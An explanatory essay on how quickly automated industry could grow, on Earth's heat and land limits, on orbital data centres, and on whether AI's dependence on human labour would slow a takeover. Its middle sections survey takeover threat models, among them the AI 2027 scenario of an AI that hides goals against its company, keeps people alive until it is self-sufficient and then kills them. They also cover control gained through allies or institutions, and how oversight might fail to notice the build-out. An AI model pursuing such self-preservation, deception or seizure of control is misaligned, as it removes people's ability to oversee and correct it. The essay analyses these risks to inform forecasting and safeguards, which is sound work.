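|---|---|---|
| Panels, with extra area to cover losses | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, but the ore costs almost nothing. When the power is sent 1,000 km, the batteries shorten the payback time. It would be 12.3 days without them, because a line that carries the midday peak needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one that carries the same energy evenly.

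A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every week if factories took no energy to build. In a fast-growing economy, the energy they do take would be spread over only a short period of production. One of the design's aluminium smelting cells takes 2.6 terajoules to build, as much energy as goes into 16 days of its output. That would hardly matter over a long working life, but if the stock of cells grows at rate g, their average age is only 1/g, or ten days at a growth rate of 0.1 a day.

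Binder repeated this calculation for 36 processes. With g measured per day, the payback time including factories is

T = 10.4 + 154g

The growth rate g also can't exceed 1/T, so at the limit gT = 1. This gives 154g² + 10.4g = 1, so g = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. At that rate, the payback time T rises to almost 19 days and the system doubles every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories increases the doubling time to 16 days.

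Those delays are very short by present standards, as most of the factories take two to three weeks to build. But if every factory took six months, about as long as Tesla's Shanghai plant took, the same equations would still give a doubling time of about five weeks. If factories were as capital-heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days, not counting delays. A doubling time of about a month therefore doesn't depend on every part of the design working as planned.

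It depends on perovskite solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight to electricity, so an average of 25% from mass-produced film over a year outdoors is a demanding target. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder used AI to estimate the size of the factories and how long they would take to build, and he warns readers not to take the precise numbers too seriously. He also assumes there will be as many robots as the work requires.

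The 16-day limit applies to one industry, and the whole economy could reach it only if nothing else grew more slowly. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics. In his tables, even free energy would raise the growth rate of the economy that grows at 1.15 a year to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would hold it back. That economy would still take five or six months to double. The thin solar system would remove one obstacle to faster growth, but nearly everything else would need a similar redesign for the economy to double in weeks.

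### Smaller machines and living things

Making machines smaller is one way to speed up the other industries. An engineer who read the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reasoned that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller. He estimated that a workshop of such machines could double in about five weeks and then make full-sized machines when needed. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule.

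Davidson and Hadshar extend the idea to nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of atoms, and argue in a Forethought research note that physical industry could eventually double in days or weeks. One argument uses experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have made. Costs have halved after every two to ten doublings of production in energy industries, and after about three in the economy as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after every one to five doublings. When robots cost half as much to make, the same resources produce twice as many, so their number grows twice as fast.

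If the number of robots doubles every year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The total stays under six years however many doublings follow, so the formula soon gives impossible speeds. Something must stop the acceleration, but experience curves can't show what will stop it or when.

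Davidson and Hadshar end their projection of robot growth at the number of robots the Earth could power. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered humanoids that used 100 watts each, there would be 10^14 of them, a billion times as many as people have built so far. By then, the time the robot population takes to double would have fallen from a year to a few days under their cautious assumptions, a few hours under their middle ones, and less than a second under their most aggressive.

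The shortest of these times conflict with known energy limits. Prices can fall for many reasons, but the best iron and aluminium works already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Even if every material in Binder's solar power system took only the minimum energy to make, the version with batteries and a 1,000 km line would need 3.4 days to generate that much energy, not counting the energy for factories. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning, which makes doubling in a few hours implausible. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and so limit growth.

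Another argument for fast industrial growth comes from biology. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex machines with brains can reproduce that fast. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an industry has to make its own steel and chips.

Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight and simple nutrients, and the fastest species double in a couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. Binder argues that nanotechnology that had to do these things would have the same storage and transmission requirements as ordinary machines, and would still need weeks to double. Tiny machines that did all their work where the sunlight fell might double their energy supply in several days. Nobody has built such machines, so there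 is much less evidence for this estimate than for the estimate of weeks.

### Waste heat

Any growing economy on Earth has to get rid of its heat. The planet's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so adding one watt per square metre takes 510 TW. People now use about 20 TW, or 0.04 watts per square metre. Reaching 510 TW would take a 25-fold increase, which is fewer than five doublings. That would take less than five years if energy use doubled every year, and about eleven weeks if it doubled every 16 days.

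One extra watt per square metre is small compared with the roughly 240 the Earth absorbs from the sun, but it is enough to affect the climate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. By the same ratio, one extra watt would cause about 0.8°C of warming. Each further doubling of energy use would double the added heat.

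*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, reports an estimate by Nachtrieb and Smith that if energy use grew at 15% a year, the recent rate for AI, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. The post notes that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then.

The post applies the calculation only to the energy that runs data centres, but that can't be right. Continuous growth of 15% a year for 67 years multiplies a quantity about 22,000 times. Starting from the 55 GW that data centres use now, this would add only 2.4 watts per square metre, which is too little to boil the oceans. To boil them, the world's whole energy use would have to grow at that rate, and it would then reach one watt per square metre much sooner, after about 22 years.

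These calculations assume that all the energy adds new heat. Fossil and nuclear fuels do, because their energy would otherwise have stayed underground. Fusion would too, even though it would emit no greenhouse gases, according to the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, quoted in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. But sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe.

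Solar power can also add heat, because panels are often darker than the ground they cover. For example, a panel might absorb 90% of the 200 watts per square metre reaching it and deliver 40 watts of electricity. Bright desert might absorb 65%, so the panel would add 50 watts of heat, or 1.25 watts for each watt of electricity. Dark ground might absorb 85%, so the panel would add only 10 watts, or 0.25 watts for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. These figures all include the heat from using the electricity.

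| Source of electricity | Heat added per watt | Electricity supply that adds 1 watt per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 3 watts | 170 TW |
| Solar on bright desert | 1.25 watts | 410 TW |
| Solar on dark ground | 0.25 watts | 2,000 TW |

A solar economy could therefore grow much larger than a nuclear one before warming the planet as much. Fossil fuels warm the planet much more than either, because the carbon dioxide they release traps heat for centuries.

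### Land, climate and moving off Earth

At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW. Binder's design, with batteries and long transmission lines, would deliver about a third less, or roughly 4,000 TW. That is 200 times the world's present energy use, which would have to double between seven and eight times to reach it. Davidson and Hadshar's 10^14 robots would need 10,000 TW, more than all the land could supply. Their conclusion would change little with a tenth as many robots.

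People would never give up all their land to solar panels, and much of it is cloudy, forested or farmed. Panels on a tenth of it would cover one and a half times the area of the Sahara and yield about 400 TW, which is 20 times present energy use, or a little over four doublings away. A nuclear economy would need far less land, but its added heat would reach one watt per square metre at 170 TW.

Panels on that scale could also change local winds and rainfall, and people might object to them long before the planet warmed noticeably. More efficient cells and floating panels at sea would raise the limit but would cost more. Each doubling of output would need twice the area, so even opening the whole ocean to solar power would allow only one or two more doublings.

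A shortage of land would be a reason to collect sunlight in space, but not necessarily to build factories there, because satellites could in principle send the power down to Earth. That energy would add to the planet's heat, as nuclear energy does, since most of it would otherwise have missed the Earth. To avoid the added heat, people would have to move the machines that use the energy into space.

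Zhu and Zhu propose moving computing into space. It seems the easiest industry to move because its product is information. They warn that a data centre in space would have to keep more heat off the Earth than its launch releases, and that cooling it would be hard. They suggest that the climate could fail abruptly at some threshold, but they don't estimate how much heat the Earth can take or give evidence of where that threshold lies.

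There may also be cheaper ways to offset the first few watts per square metre of added heat. The Earth reflects about 30% of the 340 watts per square metre that arrive from the sun. Raising that share to 30.3% would cancel one watt of added heat, and could be done with brighter surfaces or reflective particles in the air. These methods would affect some regions more than others, and governments might not agree on them. They would also become harder to rely on as the economy grew, because cancelling ten watts would require reflecting three percentage points more of the sunlight.

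Waste heat is still the strongest of these reasons to leave Earth. With better technology, people can find substitutes for scarce metals and use land more efficiently, but the energy they use on Earth ends up as heat on Earth. This heat would become a limit only for an economy many times larger than today's. The world's data centres now add about 0.0001 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface, so their heat is not yet a reason to move them into orbit.

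## What AI would need to run without people, and what that means for takeover

Automated industry could grow to the Earth's limits only if it didn't need human workers. Today's AI depends on people to mine quartz, run chip factories, repair power lines and replace failed servers. If a future AI had goals that conflicted with people's, this dependence might restrain it. People disagree about how much protection it gives, and the answer depends on whether the danger is that AI kills everyone or that it takes control.

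### If everyone died tomorrow

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes a test for self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). AI systems pass if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, power plants, mines and robots they had at the time.

Her post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, lists what this would involve. To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintained the power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for exhausted materials, cope with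 heat and pollution from their factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Whether AI passes the test depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, AI might not be able to build enough robots before the electricity failed. Chips could last for years: if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity would fail much sooner, because gas-fired power stations need a steady supply of fuel, and people run the wells and pipelines. An AI population could therefore pass with fewer robots than it would eventually need, as long as it could build more before its power supply failed.

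Cotra expects companies to install such systems soon after they become capable enough. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that automation would make production faster and cheaper, and that AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. Two years seems short compared with the time it takes to build a fab or get a grid connection. But robots could take over jobs in existing plants, so the supply of capable robots might matter more than the speed of construction.

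### Needing fewer people

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra suggests weaker milestones that may matter sooner. Forecasters could ask how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether those people need any expertise. In one such milestone, a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, an AI tells them what to do, and machines do everything else.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence measures progress by how much output an industry would lose without its people. In every major industry so far, the loss would be 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters make farmers far more productive, but without farmers they would harvest nothing. Cotra defines three thresholds:

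- **Adequacy:** machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output, because they only get in the way. Computer chess has reached this point.

Barely self-sufficient AI would have roughly reached adequacy across the whole chain from mines to data centres. Cotra expects AI research to cross the thresholds first. She would not be very surprised if it had already reached adequacy, and she thinks parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects that by then AI systems could learn physical skills from far less data than they need now, and that the main work left would be making and installing enough robots.

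These thresholds will be hard to observe. No company would hand its research to a system that could barely do it, so nobody would test whether AI could do the research without people at the point when it first became able to. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research and many robots are working, but people still do odd tasks throughout the chain and nobody knows how easily they could be replaced.

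### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving, and his median forecast is 50 years.

Lee's forecast rests largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need human help and repairs and the profit on a delivered lunch is small. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years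 ago, but the remaining 1% proved much harder than people expected.

Both examples involve products that had to compete profitably with cheap human labour while the software improved slowly. Cotra expects AI to become far more intelligent over the decade while companies automate physical production. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about robots, and how quickly a very capable AI could improve them.

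### Hands and minds

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because the hand must apply exactly the right force. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and can move in many directions. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they don't yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. One reply is that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and laser range-finders to make up for the limits of cameras.

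Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and now perform surgery through robots, so machines can do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. Denain and Rivière add that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers by improving the software.

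This evidence favours Cotra for tasks that people have prepared in advance. A surgical robot depends on staff to arrange the room around it, clean it and repair it, so its performance is weak evidence about whether a robot could crawl under a building to mend a cable. Still, Lee concedes that robot hands may not have to match a person's. If robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, companies could redesign other machines with bigger knobs, and the robots could then do most tasks.

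### Repair and numbers

Lee worries about durability at least as much as dexterity. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries. People can tolerate fragile robots while human mechanics are cheap, but self-sufficient AI would need robots to repair other robots.

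Suppose a robot breaks down after every 150 hours of work, or about six days of continuous running. If each repair takes 15 hours of robot labour, a tenth of all robot labour goes on repairs. If each takes 150 hours, repairs take up all of it. Wear also limits how many robots an industry can keep running. If each robot lasted a year, keeping 10 million at work would require 10 million new ones a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. If they lasted ten years, a million a year would be enough.

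Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from yearly doublings in production once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee accepted that costs and output become fairly predictable at that stage. But he still expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million to a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

Cotra's date doesn't require that many, since she thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If production doubled every year from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, factories would have made about 33 million by the end of 2035. The number of robots therefore doesn't rule out her forecast, provided most of them still work and can do the jobs. Output has recently grown faster than this, but few of the humanoids installed in 2025 did useful work.

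Lee also expects companies to prefer machines simpler than humanoids. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable, as long as a person brings it the parts. Companies could automate 95% to 99% of a job this way and then stop, because automating the rest would save little money. Lee would therefore treat a rapid rise in useful humanoids as evidence that he was wrong. Cotra would watch for automation of any kind in fabs and power plants, and for better robot hands.

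### What fab engineers know

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Other industries have unwritten knowledge too.

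Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI systems in this knowledge before the people disappeared, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that AI might also become so good at learning that it could do without such training. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate fabs. He suspects that a fab's routine tasks are mostly automated already and that replacing the remaining staff might save their wages without producing many more chips. Collier answered that a shortage of trained people is one of the main obstacles to building fabs in the United States. That shortage gives chipmakers a strong reason to record what their experts do. A small supplier of an obscure component has less reason to do so, but a self-sufficient AI would need that component too. Cotra expects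 general-purpose robots to cover such jobs, much as broad training taught language models to write essays, answer history questions and produce code.

Trial and error would be slow in a fab. Epoch AI assumes that logic chips take 12 weeks to make, so an engineer could complete only about four full production runs a year, one after another. AI could test many settings in parallel and check some steps without waiting for a finished chip, so it might learn much faster than people do, though not at the speed of software. Cotra's first reply therefore seems the stronger one, but it depends on experts staying at work long enough for machines to learn from them, which could not happen if an AI removed them early.

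### The last one per cent

The largest group of obstacles may be small jobs in many places. Lee mentions climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cable, moving through crawl spaces, logging and mining. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would still have to be there to do the rest.

Cotra asked whether a society with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee said no and first put the number at tens of millions, but later said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Even if machines did 99% of the work of a billion people, the rest would still take 10 million people. Sites that need someone on duty around the clock would add to the total. Each takes about 4.2 full-time workers, so 100,000 of them would employ about 420,000 people, even if each person had little to do.

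However, an AI population would not need all of today's economy, because robots don't need restaurants, schools or most farms. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. If the figure is 30 million, machines would have to take over 99.99% of that work before 3,000 people could do the rest. Designers could remove some of the remaining jobs by replacing buried cables with ones that robots can reach, or by closing awkward mines. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to count the jobs that would be left, and Cotra calls for a study that would do this and repeat the count over time.

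Lee is more convincing on this point if the change is sudden, because there are many odd jobs and nobody is paid much to automate them. His case is weaker if the change takes several decades, or if AI could design machines as versatile as people.

### How dependence could slow a takeover

Lee has used the same physical obstacles to argue against the fear that AI will suddenly destroy humanity. Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

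1. AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, and people supply them. An AI that removed people too early would soon lose its own power and stop getting new chips.
2. To do without people, it would need robots, factories and mines that take years to build.
3. Construction on that scale is visible.
4. People would therefore have time to notice the danger and stop it.

In the comments on an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers trying to build an army. Large factories need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local authorities would want to know what each factory was for. The people building the weapons would become suspicious, and some would tell the government. Lee concludes that the project would fail long before the army became a threat.

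The amount of construction needed supports him. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An industry that could also supply its own electricity would be larger still, and doubling America's electricity output would most plausibly take at least four to five years.

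The first step assumes that the AI is trying to survive and judges its situation correctly. A system that isn't trying to survive, or that makes a bad mistake, could still do terrible harm. But the step is very hard to dispute for an AI that is trying to survive. Cotra also makes the point that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

Slow construction doesn't necessarily mean slow progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the bottlenecks that hold back AI research, such as a shortage of computing, from those that hold back automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. If better algorithms let researchers get round the research bottlenecks, AI could become far more intelligent than people while robots were still scarce. People would then have years to respond, but they would be dealing with a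 system that could out-think them.

### Takeover after a robot build-out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how this might happen. In 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best AI has goals of its own and is working against the company. A committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. By December a more capable successor is advising senior officials and members of Congress. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

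The robot build-out begins only after that point, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there for high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply everything themselves, and it grows faster than that because they also trade with the human economy.

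The last part of the scenario, which Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027* quotes, is set in 2030. Factories and solar panels spread around the remaining human settlements for about three months before the AI kills nearly everyone. Extinction follows the loss of control by about two and a half years, which fits the first step of Lee's argument because the AI waits until it no longer needs people.

The build-out in *AI 2027* looks too fast. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. That is above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for two years later, though they assume human engineers, while *AI 2027* puts superintelligent AI in charge of the factories. The scenario cites the wartime conversion of car plants and notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But better management can't quickly produce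 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, or the precision gears they would need.

If the build-out took ten years, the AI in this story would have to keep people alive for longer, but it would not have to give up control. People would have more time to discover what had happened, which could matter a great deal, though they would have to recover power they had already lost.

One benefit of AI's dependence on people before 2028 is that it makes open violence less attractive and leaves persuasion and ordinary politics as alternatives. In the scenario, the AI could perhaps seize power openly in late 2027, but it judges this too risky because people could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions instead.

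### Takeover through new technology

In another kind of scenario, AI takes over without the years of visible construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and they expect such an AI to invent technologies far beyond ours. The example critics and supporters discuss most is self-copying nanotechnology.

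Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could direct research in biology laboratories until they produce small, partly biological machines that reproduce. AI could then become self-sufficient without ever building a large stock of ordinary robots. A commenter on the online version of Forethought's research note describes a similar sequence, in which biological robots come first and conventional factories, mines and power plants come later.

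In these scenarios the AI first needs a laboratory, a working design and a way to test it. None of these requires a new industry, so a government watching for robot factories might see nothing unusual. The machines could then multiply in days or weeks, if nanotechnology can work as fast as its advocates expect. A commenter on *How Quickly Could Robots Scale Up* treats Yudkowsky's nanotechnology as the fastest case for an AI build-out, and wartime industrial growth sped up by a factor of perhaps five as the slowest.

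Nobody knows whether an AI would take weeks or decades to invent a self-copying machine. Living cells prove that such machines can exist, but not that anyone could design a new kind quickly. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers make aircraft that beat birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near making one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy. He thinks enough clever AI would probably find a way, though it might take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can call a fast route very unlikely. Experiments take time no matter who plans them, which is a reason to doubt the shortest estimates.

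Even a successful design for self-copying machines might leave the AI dependent on people. Machines that could build only bodies would reduce what the AI needed from people, but it would still need chips from human-run fabs unless the machines could also make chips or something that replaced them. The commenter on Forethought's note allows for this possibility, saying that growth would be faster if biotechnology could produce computing directly.

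### Control while people still run everything

AI could also gain control without replacing human workers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more intelligent than people could take control, because so many copies could work together. By the estimate based on GPT-5's work, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run almost 300 million digital workers, comparable to the population of a large country, without anyone building anything new.

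Lee objects to Karnofsky's claim that AIs could "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". This is a good objection to a plan that requires building a new army, but it is weaker if AI systems win over people who already have armies. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials worry little about what an escaped AI could do alone and much more about what it could do with a hostile government. They compare the AI to Hernán Cortés, who brought down the Aztec capital with an army mostly of local allies.

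A comment on Lee's article draws the opposite lesson from the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans brought guns and other metal weapons that they would otherwise have needed decades to make. Both readings can be right, since Cortés had useful equipment that he didn't have to make and allies who supplied most of the soldiers. An AI that began with no physical equipment would depend even more on allies, but it could offer them knowledge more valuable than guns.

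AI could take over without a plan or a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI filled more of those roles, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted, even if every AI did roughly what its owner asked. On this account, being needed protects people, and ordinary automation gradually removes that protection.

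People could still run the mines and power stations through much of this process. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Rulers have always relied on farmers for food, but this has seldom given farmers control. A strike works only if enough workers join and can hold out, and workers who depended on AI for their wages, medicine and electricity would suffer if they switched it off.

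Lee doubts that people would accept an AI telling them exactly what to do all day. They might well refuse if ordered to obey it, but they might accept well-paid work whose instructions came from a machine. One reader of his newsletter points out that millions of people, including warehouse staff and drivers with navigation apps, already trust automated systems and follow their directions. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how an AI would get from causing traffic jams to taking over the world. He agreed with another reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he wants them to keep it away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

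### Extinction and control

Control and survival without people require different things, which is why the dependence argument gives such uneven protection:

| Scenario | Needed to gain control | Needed to survive without people |
|---|---|---|
| Robot build-out (*AI 2027*) | Influence over a leading AI company and governments | Power plants, fabs, mines and many millions of robots |
| New technology (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A laboratory and a working design | Machines that copy themselves, plus chips or a replacement for them |
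| People run the infrastructure (Karnofsky; *Gradual Disempowerment*) | Data centres, and enough people who follow AI instructions or advice | The same physical industry as in the first row |

The argument against AI deliberately causing human extinction is strong. Any AI that wanted to keep running would have to finish everything in the last column before it killed people off. With ordinary technology that would take years, probably more than *AI 2027* allows. Fast nanotechnology is the main exception, but nobody has yet shown that it is possible.

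The argument is much less reassuring about loss of control, because nothing in the middle column requires a large new physical industry. Forethought's note says that many routes to AI takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure, so a slower industrial explosion would delay them. It would not delay a takeover that relied on existing infrastructure and the people who run it.

The protection also weakens before the number of necessary people reaches zero. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers needs the cooperation of a large part of society, but Cotra warns that if it needs only a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. The number is therefore worth tracking even if Lee is right that complete self-sufficiency is 50 years away, because it might fall from 30 million to 30,000 decades before it reaches zero.

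### Built for profit or rivalry

The third and fourth steps of the dependence argument are that people would notice the construction and that they would stop it. These steps work best if the construction looks hostile, but companies and governments have their own reasons to build everything a self-sufficient AI would need. Robot factories would earn money, automated mines would lower the price of metals, and a fab that needed no night-shift workers would be easier to staff. People would see the construction and might welcome it.

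*AI 2027* makes this central to its story, in which governments create the zones because they fear each other, investors pay for the factories, and displaced workers build them. An inspector who visited one of these factories would find it making robots, as its owners intended. The danger would come from the goals of the AI directing the factory, which the inspector could not learn from inspecting the building.

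Rivalry between countries would make automation harder to stop. In a Forethought podcast on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider whether a country with twice its rival's GDP might gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double, though a larger economy would not automatically have better weapons. They also ask whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so that they could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. If leaders believed either claim, they would weigh warnings about the long-term risks of automation against a more immediate fear of falling behind.

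Governments can halt visible construction. Texas did so with data centres in August 2026, over concerns much more ordinary than takeover. But environmental permitting resumed in November, and a halt in one state does little to slow projects elsewhere. The Texas case supports the claim that people can notice and respond, though it gives less reason to think they could sustain a worldwide halt for years against strong commercial pressure.

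One of Lee's readers suggests keeping AI dependent on people by banning robots with human-level dexterity. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on remote control, because inspectors could detect a dexterous robot more easily than they could tell whether a robot was connected to the internet. The ban would have to apply everywhere, and the reader admits it would be extremely costly. Lee wants people to stay in control of the physical world, but another reader objects that this would cost the economy more than making AI want what people want, if researchers can learn how. A ban on dexterous robots also wouldn't stop an AI from gaining control through people.

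A less expensive first step is to watch for signs that AI is becoming less dependent on people. Cotra suggests asking how an AI with hostile goals would try to become self-sufficient, and then looking for evidence of it. Her proposed map of the production chain would help by showing which jobs AI still needed people to do. A government that wanted to keep some control could then reserve those jobs for people.

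## Data centres in orbit

A satellite needs no grid connection and has no neighbours to object to it. SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and several smaller companies therefore want to run AI on satellites that carry their own solar panels. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres. Satellite executives thought the votes strengthened their case, according to Saxena (2026), *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*. But people would still have to make the chips, solar panels and radiators on Earth and then launch them.

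### Sunlight and heat

Most designs use a low orbit that follows the line between day and night, where a satellite is almost never in the Earth's shadow and so hardly needs batteries. It receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre. If 22%-efficient cells cover 90% of a panel, each square metre supplies about 270 watts, and a megawatt takes 3,700 square metres, roughly half a football pitch. On a sunny site on the ground, Binder's design supplies 40 watts per square metre, so a megawatt would take 25,000 square metres.

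In space there is no air or water to carry away the chips' heat, so a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

P = εσAT⁴

- P is the power radiated, in watts.
- ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect radiator. It is about 0.9 for a good one.
- σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.
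- A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvin.

At 300 K (27°C), a square metre of surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 watts. A flat panel that radiates from both sides emits 826 watts per square metre, so getting rid of a megawatt of heat takes about 1,210 square metres of panel. Saxena cites an industry figure of 13,000 square feet, which is the same area.

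A real radiator also absorbs some heat from the Earth and the sun. ACS's *Pings in space* gives only about 300 watts per square metre for the radiators on Google's test satellite. At that rate, each megawatt would need 3,300 square metres of radiator. Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 350 K, or 77°C, the calculation gives 650 square metres per megawatt, but the chips would have to be hotter than that for heat to flow to the radiator.

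These radiator areas are no larger than those of the solar panels, so physics doesn't rule out cooling a data centre in orbit. The difficulty is moving heat from the chips, which can give off over 100,000 watts per square metre, to such a large surface without adding much weight. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged in *Data Centers in Space* (2026) that cooling on this scale was unproven. It added that a large orbital data centre would need bigger solar arrays than any yet assembled in space.

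### Links, radiation and repairs

Google's Project Suncatcher plan avoids giant structures by dividing the work among many small satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan and the company's first tests.

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. The Google researchers estimate that each link between satellites must carry about 10 terabits a second, while today's commercial laser links carry at most 0.1 terabits a second. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so over long distances the light received falls with the square of the distance. Google would therefore fly its satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart, in a cluster of 81 with a radius of one kilometre. Its engineers have sent 0.8 terabits a second each way over a short path in the laboratory.

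Google estimates that a current Starlink internet satellite has 28 kW of solar panels. If each satellite in the cluster had the same, the cluster would supply 2.3 MW. The largest training runs drew more than 100 MW in 2025, so a run of that size would need over 40 linked clusters. Serving users should be easier, because a single satellite with enough chips could hold a complete copy of a model. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one long satellite for this work, with half-metre copper cables between its computing panels.

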